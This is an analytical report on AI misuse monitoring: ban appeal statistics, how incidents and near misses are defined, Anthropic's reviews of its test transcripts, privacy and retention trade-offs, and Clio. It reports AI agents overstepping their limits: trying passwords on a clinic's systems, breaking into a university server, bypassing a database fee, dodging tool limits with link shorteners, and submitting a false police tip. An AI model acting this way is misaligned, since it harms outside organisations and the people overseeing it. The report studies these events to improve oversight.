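| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

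The 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025) and the latest figures from Anthropic (2026). For late 2025, the numbers of appeals and reversals come directly from Anthropic, and the number of bans is Anthropic's total as quoted by the campaign group No AI Lockout. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, according to its August 2025 report.

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods in the table. Fraudulent account networks could explain much of the increase, since one operator may hold thousands of accounts, but the totals do not separate these networks from individual users. The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them.

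These numbers aren't enough to calculate the rate of wrongful bans, because only about 3.5% of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or about one in every 270 bans. That figure looks too low, since some honest users never appeal and reviewers can uphold a mistaken ban. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes. That looks too high, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

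No AI Lockout argues that public pressure can make a company re-examine a case, while ordinary users can only submit a form. It calls for every private appeal to receive a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access. OpenAI reversed the television researcher's ban after it had caused a public argument, though this doesn't prove that publicity led to the reversal.

Anthropic could better estimate its error rate by having a second group of analysts re-examine a random sample of bans, including bans that nobody appealed. The analysts should not know the original decisions, so the sample would also need some accounts that the company had investigated and cleared. Reviewing those accounts would help Anthropic find cases of the opposite error, where an investigator accepted a harmless explanation for dangerous work.

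## Near misses and how logs reveal them

Re-examining closed cases can also reveal events that nearly caused harm but went unnoticed. To count these near misses, a company must first decide what qualifies, and the main published definitions differ.

### Three ways to define a near miss

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They describe a sequence that leads to harm, starting with a hazard, which is a condition of the system that could contribute to harm. The hazard becomes a situation once the system interacts with the outside world. Any event that follows is either a harm event or a near miss.

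Larkfield's agent went through most of this sequence. The company let customers grant network access without listing the allowed systems, which was a hazard. It became a situation when a customer used that setting in a live run. The password attempt was the near miss. If the agent had got past the second login code and copied the patient records, that would have been a harm event.

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions with only two levels. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Larkfield's careless permission setting and the accepted password would both be hazards, although the password brought the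 clinic much closer to harm.

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive for hospitals, power companies and other important organisations, has a separate category for near misses. These are events that could have compromised the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services but did not, whether or not somebody intervened to stop them.

| | Dangerous condition | Event that could have caused harm | Event that caused harm |
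|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Hazard, then situation | Near miss, a type of incident | Harm event, a type of incident |
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard | Incident |
| NIS2 | Vulnerability or cyber threat | Near miss | Incident |

A company's report of ten incidents could mean ten harmful events or, on Wei and Heim's definition, ten near misses and no harm. NIS2 uses a different threshold, which is whether an event compromised data or a service. An agent that opens a confidential file without permission has caused an incident under NIS2 even if nobody is worse off. But if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the patient ignores it, NIS2 has no category for the event, since the advice didn't compromise any data or service.

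### Whether a refused request is a near miss

NIS2's wording supports counting refused requests as near misses, because a filter that blocks a dangerous question has successfully prevented an answer the model might otherwise have given.

Counting every refused query as a near miss would make the category almost useless. In Anthropic's December 2025 test, its classifiers would have refused 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a provider with 10 million queries a day would record 5,000 near misses daily, most of them probably harmless questions that the classifiers had misjudged. Even from a malicious request, a provider learns little about its system's weaknesses if the first safeguard reliably stops it.

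It makes more sense to record a refused request as an attempt rather than a near miss, unless an earlier safeguard failed or the refusal was luck. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Engineers can check whether a refusal was luck by sending the request to a test copy of the model 100 times. If the copy answers 15 times, a user who asked five times would have had about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. In that case, the original refusal was a near miss, and the engineers have found a weakness to fix.

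Attempts still belong in the log, but in a separate count.

### What near misses look like in a log

Some near misses are cases of misuse that a safeguard stopped late. Log timestamps show how late, and the last completed step shows how close the user came to succeeding. In the Oxford benchmark's phishing example, an alert that stopped the agent between collecting the passwords and sending out any data would have prevented the final theft, but the victims would still have had to change their passwords.

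In other cases nothing stopped the misuse, but no harm is known. The output shows that the model provided what the user wanted, but the log usually doesn't show what happened next, as in Anthropic's biology investigations. Harm may still have occurred, and a victim may report it months later.

A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. One sign is a gap in the records, such as three days of chats with no classifier scores. If the company still has the text, engineers can run the repaired classifier on it to see what got through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar check, in which the company ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent tests of unreleased models. The monitors found configuration mistakes in several sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the models. The models had used these mistakes, but none had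 compromised a system outside the sandbox.

Agents that exceed their permissions without doing damage are hard to find because their tools often work without errors, as they did in Larkfield's run. A search for failed actions will miss them.

### Six log entries

These invented entries show how the distinctions work in practice.

| | What the log shows | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chatbot user asks how to make a nerve agent. A classifier blocks the question and the user leaves. | Attempt |
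| 2 | A model writes half of a program for stealing passwords before a classifier stops it. The half that the user received does not run. | Near miss |
| 3 | A maintenance agent deletes a shop's live order database instead of the test copy. Staff restore it from a backup 40 minutes later. | Incident |
| 4 | An update switches off a classifier from June 2 to June 5. A later scan of the stored chats finds nothing harmful. | Hazard |
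| 5 | An agent restricted to one project folder opens a payroll file in another. Nothing from the file appears in its later output. | Near miss, but an incident under NIS2 |
| 6 | A model gives a user a working exploit for a hospital scanner. A monitor finds the chat 12 days later, and no hospital has reported an attack. | Near miss for now |

The first entry is an attempt because the first safeguard worked and nothing suggests it worked by luck. In the second, the user received part of the harmful program, and the classifier only just stopped the rest.

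The third entry is an incident rather than a near miss because the shop could not process orders for 40 minutes. The backup allowed a quick recovery, which reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

In the fourth case, the scan found nothing that could have hurt anyone. Wei and Heim would call it a situation, because the system was in use while the classifier was off. If the scan had found one dangerous answer, the company would have a near miss or an incident to investigate.

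The payroll file is the hardest case to classify. Nobody seems to have lost anything, so it is a near miss if the test is harm. But the agent read confidential data without permission, which is enough to make it an incident under NIS2.

The sixth entry needs a date for another check, because twelve days is a short time for a hospital to discover an intrusion. If a hospital reports an attack, the company should reclassify the event.

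### Anthropic's review of its own transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic conducted an unusually large search for unintended actions in records of its own tests and internal use of Claude. The findings depended heavily on which records it searched.

The review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the simulation was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

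Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could disclose the cases quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case in it, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but no others as serious.

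Finding all four again is some evidence that the method worked, but a scan that caught only half of such cases would still catch all four one time in 16. The first stage could also have discarded a transcript with no obvious web address before the second stage checked it.

After this, the company looked for less serious events and published the results on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

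- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes both cases and quotes Anthropic's general explanation that Claude tends to work around a restriction when it should stop.

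Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Some would still count as incidents under NIS2's definition, because running commands on another organisation's server compromises that server even if nothing breaks. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The best-known case began at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a tip form. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

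Anthropic's instructions forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny reports that they did not forbid submitting forms in general. Anthropic thought Claude was producing sample content and that it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that checks tips. If the harm in question is a misled investigation, this was a near miss. The last safeguard belonged to the police, and Anthropic could not control it or know whether it would work.

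The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. A note in Anthropic's own report gives the second date as October 8. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Had the tip got through, detectives could have spent more than two months looking into a witness who did not exist.

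The order of the search probably explains much of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic first looked for events as severe as the earlier intrusions, and only then for milder ones. That order is sensible with a backlog of millions of transcripts, but it would have been unnecessary if a monitor had checked form submissions as they happened. A 30-day limit on keeping transcripts would have erased this transcript by mid-August.

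Anthropic shut down the automated test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company was changing its training to make similar actions less likely.

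Anthropic tested new software on the cases in the report, and it blocked all of them. This was a minimal test, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like. The company also has a classifier that is meant to detect models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That design would have helped more with the intrusions than with the police tip, where Claude used an ordinary public form.

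Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### Lessons from aviation and other industries

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

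The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports under the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

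Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment. People who expect a fine will not volunteer the facts, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

AI companies have one advantage over airlines in the 1970s, because logs record an agent's actions even if nobody reports them. But logs rarely record why an engineer left a test connected to the internet, or whether a colleague had already raised the problem. A company that punishes staff for honest mistakes may therefore not learn what went wrong, even if its logs are complete.

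The evidence is usually split among several parties. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. In one emergency-room study, patients, their families and hospital risk managers reported problems that doctors and nurses had not.

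Identifying the Philadelphia tip as a near miss also required records from both Anthropic and the police. Anthropic's transcript showed that an AI had invented the tip, and the police records showed that it had gone to spam.

Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the company had still not passed on new instructions to other plants 18 months later, when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island and about half of that reactor's core melted.

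### Why raw counts mislead

The number of near misses a company finds is the product of three quantities:

near misses found = N × p × d

N is the number of uses, p is the true rate of near misses per use, and d is the share of near misses that the company detects. A typical report includes only their product, N × p × d.

A company runs its agents a million times in the spring. One run in 10,000 is a near miss, and the monitor detects 20% of these, so the company reports 20 near misses. In the autumn, the company runs its agents two million times, has halved the true near-miss rate and detects 60% of near misses, so it reports 60. Each run is half as likely to go wrong as before, but a journalist who compared only the two reported figures would conclude that the agents had become three times as dangerous.

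Aviation has the same problem. NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports about an issue does not show how common it is, because reporting is voluntary.

Companies often leave out the denominator. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report does not give the number of events, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Even a published denominator can mislead. The July scan found three intrusions in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider scan found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is thousands of times lower because the wider scan included many transcripts in which the model had no internet access and could not have broken into anything, not because Claude became that much safer.

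A narrow test produced a very different rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This is the easiest of the three rates to interpret because every run offered the same opportunity. But we can still infer little from it about ordinary customers, who use models with safeguards and mostly don't ask them to break into things.

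### Why the ratio to disasters changes

A fixed ratio of near misses to disasters would be useful. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed one in 1931, estimating that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers came to treat this ratio as a general law and assumed that fewer small accidents would mean fewer deaths.

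The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people at a site where managers had taken low rates of personal injury as a sign of safety. Slips and falls have different causes from fuel explosions, so preventing them had done little to reduce the risk of an explosion.

The ratio also changes when safeguards do. If Larkfield's agents found working passwords for other companies' systems 100 times a year, and a second login code blocked them 99 times, Larkfield would have 99 near misses and one intrusion. If half of those systems then dropped the second code, near misses would fall to about 50 a year, while intrusions would rise from one to about 50.

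### Near misses as predictors

Disasters are too rare to provide much data, which is the best argument for learning from near misses. If a company has had no disaster in 1,000 runs of a new agent, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit. It might see dozens of near misses in the same period. If it also knows how often the last safeguard fails, it can estimate the danger:

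expected harm events = events that reach the last safeguard × chance that it fails

With 40 such events a year and a safeguard that fails 1% of the time, the company should expect 0.4 harm events a year, or one every two and a half years.

Learning from near misses works best when they have the same causes as disasters, as at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested whether the causes were the same in British railway data and found qualified support. Their result is compatible with the failure of Heinrich's ratio, because two kinds of event can share causes without occurring in a fixed proportion.

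The method works less well for misuse because attackers, unlike valves, can learn from failure. An attacker who fails at the second login code may come back with a way round it, and the company could then no longer rely on the 1% failure rate. The worst misuse may also have no earlier near misses of its own, since somebody who gets help with a biological weapon needs to succeed only once.

Near misses can also make people complacent. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before 1986, and managers took each safe return as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. That year a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risky option than people who did not.

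Near misses seem reasonably good at predicting accidental failures by agents. An agent that submits a form it should have left alone will probably do so again until somebody changes its instructions or tools. Near misses are poor at predicting rare, deliberate attacks. In those cases, they are mainly useful for showing which safeguard nearly failed, and a company can act on that without predicting the next attack.

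A company that wants to know whether its agents are improving should keep its monitor's detection rate constant. It can measure that rate by hiding known near misses among its test transcripts and counting how many the monitor finds. If it still has last quarter's logs, it can also run the new monitor on them, so that the near-miss counts for both quarters come from the same monitor.

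## Privacy, and the use that providers cannot see

A company that keeps three months of logs to test a new monitor is storing its users' private conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and businesses paste in contracts and source code. Most of these people and businesses have done nothing wrong, so most of the text covered by a broad search for misuse is innocent.

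### The case against broad reading

Monitoring can do harm even if nothing leaks, because people who expect a stranger to read their questions may not ask them. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence in 2013. The evidence for chatbots is less direct, but someone who is afraid to ask about overdose symptoms goes without important information. A provider can't measure this harm from its logs because unasked questions don't appear there.

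Thieves and courts can also obtain stored conversations. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A court can therefore suspend a provider's promise to delete text. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, since it had no text of theirs to preserve.

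The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows security logs, but a company must have a lawful reason for holding personal data, collect no more than it needs and delete it when the need ends. It is hard to determine whether a company needs every user's prompts to find a few attackers.

Two American civil-liberties groups raised privacy in their comments on NIST's draft guidelines for dual-use models. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) objected to the first draft's "light-touch approach" to consumer privacy, including its suggestion that a safeguard might be worth using even if it reduced users' privacy. EPIC argued that poor privacy makes misuse easier, and asked NIST to list data breaches among the threats. Most of its evidence concerned training data, but stored prompts can also be a target for theft.

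The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT, supported monitoring in its comments on the second draft but opposed "indiscriminately" accessing users' conversations. It wanted NIST to recommend techniques that show developers only anonymous, aggregated information.

### How providers limit access

Providers reply that software does nearly all the reading. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, by default, no employee can read the conversations the company retains from business customers who use its most capable models. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

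These limits reduce snooping and abuse by staff, but every innocent conversation that a classifier flags still becomes available for human review. The limits also don't stop a court from demanding the text.

The sooner a company deletes conversations, the fewer a thief or court can obtain. A company that handles 10 million conversations a day holds 300 million at any time if it keeps them for 30 days, and 900 million if it keeps them for 90. But deleting them sooner also leaves less evidence when a victim reports an attack late.

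### How Clio works

Aggregate analysis tries to learn what many users are doing without showing an analyst any one user's words. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It processes a batch of conversations in seven steps:

1. Claude extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software counts simple attributes, such as the number of turns.
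2. Another model turns each topic description into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, groups conversations with similar embeddings.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. A model checks every summary, and Clio removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
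7. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and move down to narrower subjects.

The clustering step looks for group centres that make this total small:

total = Σ ‖ eᵢ − c(i) ‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and c(i) is the centre of its group. The algorithm assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

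Tamkin and colleagues counted information as private if it could identify a person, small organisation or village. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known subjects. Clio put 94% in the correct broad category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. In a separate privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final summaries. The 94% figure measures sorting by topic, so Clio could be better or worse at recognising abuse.

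### Finding abuse with Clio

Clio revealed coordinated abuse that was not apparent from individual conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also revealed a network of accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude.

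The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's misuse classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the classifiers' flag rate. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged advice on CVs, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison would not have revealed any mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

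CDT cited Clio as evidence that developers can monitor for malicious use while seeing only anonymous, aggregated data. But when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations. That describes the research version, but in the safety version, designated staff may read flagged conversations after the system finds a suspicious group.

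This would be hard to avoid, because anonymous trends don't show a provider which account to ban. The same problem limits differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the published result. Such a guarantee would suit research on how people use AI, but a result that barely depends on any one person can't identify an attacker. Aggregation can still help staff decide where to look, so they need to open fewer conversations.

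Clio also works poorly for rare misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a single extreme case and can't prove that something isn't happening. It is therefore more useful against a spam network than against one person seeking help with a pathogen.

### Clio since 2024

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic (2026) let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only summaries and counts. Anthropic sent aggregated data on apparent misuse to its Safeguards team. It also removed or edited some categories, less than 5% in each study, because they described ways around its safeguards.

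Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the summaries can exaggerate harm. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even when nothing went wrong. A safety team that counted "concerning" groups without offering Claude a "no problem" option could exaggerate harm in the same way.

The evidence on privacy is mixed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical chats. They assumed that an outsider could add conversations to the data and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. They recovered the target's disease from up to 65% of the chats, with almost no wrong answers. The share fell when Clio processed more conversations at once.

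For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published summaries, and they could not. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The specialists didn't test the kind of attack that Annamalai and colleagues had used, which Anthropic considers impractical, partly because the company samples conversations at random and reveals the sampling dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know the study's design in advance.

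Random sampling seems to be the better defence. The experiments assumed that the target's chat was in the data, but if Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations at random from 500 million, each chat would have a one in 2,000 chance of being included, and an attacker could not raise that chance. Sampling protects a named target in a single study, but it is not the formal guarantee that Annamalai and colleagues want.

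### Zero data retention

Clio's safety runs exclude certain trusted organisations with zero data retention, because even aggregate analysis needs text. OpenAI keeps its zero-retention customers' prompts and answers out of its abuse logs, but it still has their account, billing and usage data, and its classifiers still check each interaction as it happens. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. OpenAI could use these records to notice a sudden jump in volume or a series of alerts, but it could not reread the conversations or search them for a newly discovered kind of attack.

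The customer may still have a full log. If Larkfield had zero retention with its model's developer, Larkfield's own records would still contain all ten events from the clinic run. Larkfield has good reasons to investigate them, but if a customer is the attacker, nobody else has the text.

Anthropic faced this problem in the chikungunya investigation. The platform that served the researchers used a zero-retention service, so Anthropic could not see its content. A blocked request led Anthropic to the platform, but that request would normally have gone through the same service. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

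OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with systems that leave the text under the customer's control. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated monitors to look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI says its staff receive only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the details and can choose to share them in an appeal. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, and Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

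The current terms offer several arrangements for business customers:

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who at the provider can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: zero retention | Not stored, apart from the flagged images | Nobody, apart from the flagged images |
| OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Nobody, apart from the flagged images |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | Encrypted on OpenAI's systems | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
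| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag | Human reviewers |
| Anthropic: default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, mainly for flagged text |
| Anthropic: temporary zero retention for Fable | Not stored | Nobody |

OpenAI can move a customer from zero retention to Private Retention, or to Safety Retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must give the customer written notice first, which is fair to honest businesses but also warns any that are dishonest. Anthropic offers temporary zero retention to eligible customers for their own internal applications, and may withdraw it in response to misuse. The offer covers the Fable models but not Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. In 2025, Google's Gemini API terms set a 55-day retention period for abuse monitoring,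 but those terms predate its current models.

Customer-controlled storage works best when the customer is a victim, such as a bank with a stolen key. The bank can read the flagged conversations and has a strong reason to stop the thief. If the customer is the suspect, the provider has only a category and a severity score to act on, even though an analyst who could read the text would often clear the customer in minutes.

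In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, describes technology that could make the privacy promises easier to check. Confidential computing protects data even while a computer is processing it, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which software is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges, and each could create pressure to let someone see the text.

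### Cloud platforms

Anthropic doesn't always hold the records covered by its retention rule when customers use Claude through another company's cloud. Amazon keeps the text from Amazon Bedrock, and Google keeps the text from its Agent Platform. Anthropic is in charge of the data from Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that customers also reach through Amazon.

Where its contracts allow, a cloud company can match prompts with information the model's developer may not have, such as a customer's payment history and rented servers. It might notice that an account using Claude to write malware also rents the machines that distribute it. But it can't see what the same person does on a rival's platform, so a stateful monitor that covers one platform has only part of the evidence. To connect the parts, the companies need to share alerts or account identifiers.

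### Resellers

A reseller can combine many customers in one account. In Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case, the reseller's relay and its dozen or so customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The reseller would know which customer sent each request if it kept records, but Anthropic had only the combined traffic.

The developer can still detect some signs of a relay, such as unrelated projects in several languages or logins through a known proxy. It can also use the topic, system prompt and timing of conversations to group them by probable user. These clues are uncertain, because a company with a dozen departments could produce a similar mixture. A legitimate deployer can help by attaching to each request a scrambled identifier for the user who sent it. The developer can then block one user without learning that person's name or cutting off the deployer's other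 users.

Customers who avoid a provider's logs by using an unauthorised reseller may end up with less privacy. Anthropic found that some resellers save conversations without their users' knowledge and sell them to AI developers. It alleged that SenseTime had bought such transcripts, and that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days without telling them. Some of those requests contained live passwords and internal code from major companies.

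### Models that people download

When somebody downloads a model's weights and runs them on a private computer, the developer receives no prompts, answers or account details, and any logs stay with the user. The developer also can't cut off access or force the user to install a better safeguard.

A business that hosts the model for others can keep logs and use the same detectors as any other provider, including probes. A company that only rents out the computers can see just the account and its computing load, and heavy use could come from a malware developer or a hospital analysing scans. Outside these companies, evidence may come from the attacker's other purchases or the victim's network.

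Some users combine downloaded and hosted models, so the hosted model's provider can still see part of their work. Anthropic found a suspected Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build electronic-warfare software and connected it to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could investigate the work done with Claude and ban the account, but it could not investigate or block use of the other model.

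A hospital or law firm can protect its clients' secrets well by running a downloaded model. Strict retention rules on hosted models give these organisations, as well as attackers, a reason to switch to downloaded ones. The main opportunity to limit misuse of downloadable models therefore comes before release, when a developer can still test their capabilities and decide whether to publish the weights.

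### Requiring retention for the riskiest capabilities

Anthropic tried a broad retention requirement in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5. It hoped to catch attacks such as repeated variations on a blocked prompt and long extortion campaigns. It later added that thieves had stolen business customers' credentials, and that it had found such cases hard to detect without monitoring traffic. In those cases, retention would protect the customer as well as the public.

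Business customers objected strongly. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Anthropic discussed the rule with more than 100 business customers and found that they generally understood its security value, but many still found the models difficult to use, especially in regulated industries. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outside company will keep their documents, and keeping them for even 30 days would break that promise.

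Competition made the rule harder to maintain. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI previewed its alternative about a week later. By early September, Anthropic had offered eligible customers temporary zero retention. A company that monitors more strictly than its rivals can lose customers to them without making anyone safer, which is a reason to apply any such requirement to all developers.

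Anthropic's cases give limited support for tying the requirement to the most powerful models. Its September report covered misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, which involved distillation, concerned Fable or Mythos. The rule would still have allowed zero retention on most of the models in the report. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away from Fable and Mythos, but those models were also on general or limited release for only part of the reporting period.

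Requiring retention makes more sense when a customer wants capabilities that the provider normally blocks, such as professional virology or developing software exploits. These customers have already agreed to explain who they are and what they are doing, and the provider has removed some of the filters that would otherwise limit the damage from misuse. A bank that uses the same model to summarise contracts could keep zero retention, with the ordinary filters switched on.

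This narrower rule would miss some attacks. Someone with the bank's stolen key could still run a campaign of innocent-looking requests, and the provider would have no text to search afterwards. Customer-controlled monitoring might cover that case without giving the provider the bank's documents. Before relying on it, OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same simulated attacks through customer-controlled storage and through ordinary retained logs, then compare recall and false alarms. If the results were similar, there would be little reason to make the bank hand over its text.

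## Legal duties to monitor use and keep records

Anthropic could relax its retention requirement within three months because the company had set the rule itself. Other duties to monitor AI or keep records come from laws, which a company cannot waive, as well as from codes that companies choose to sign and nonbinding guidance. Most of the binding duties concern whether a product works safely, whether a developer follows its own published policy, or who received controlled goods. Few require a company to look for people who misuse AI.

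### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A coding agent like Larkfield's would normally fall into neither group. The rules bind the deployers that use a system and the provider that markets it under its own name, whether the provider developed it or had it developed.

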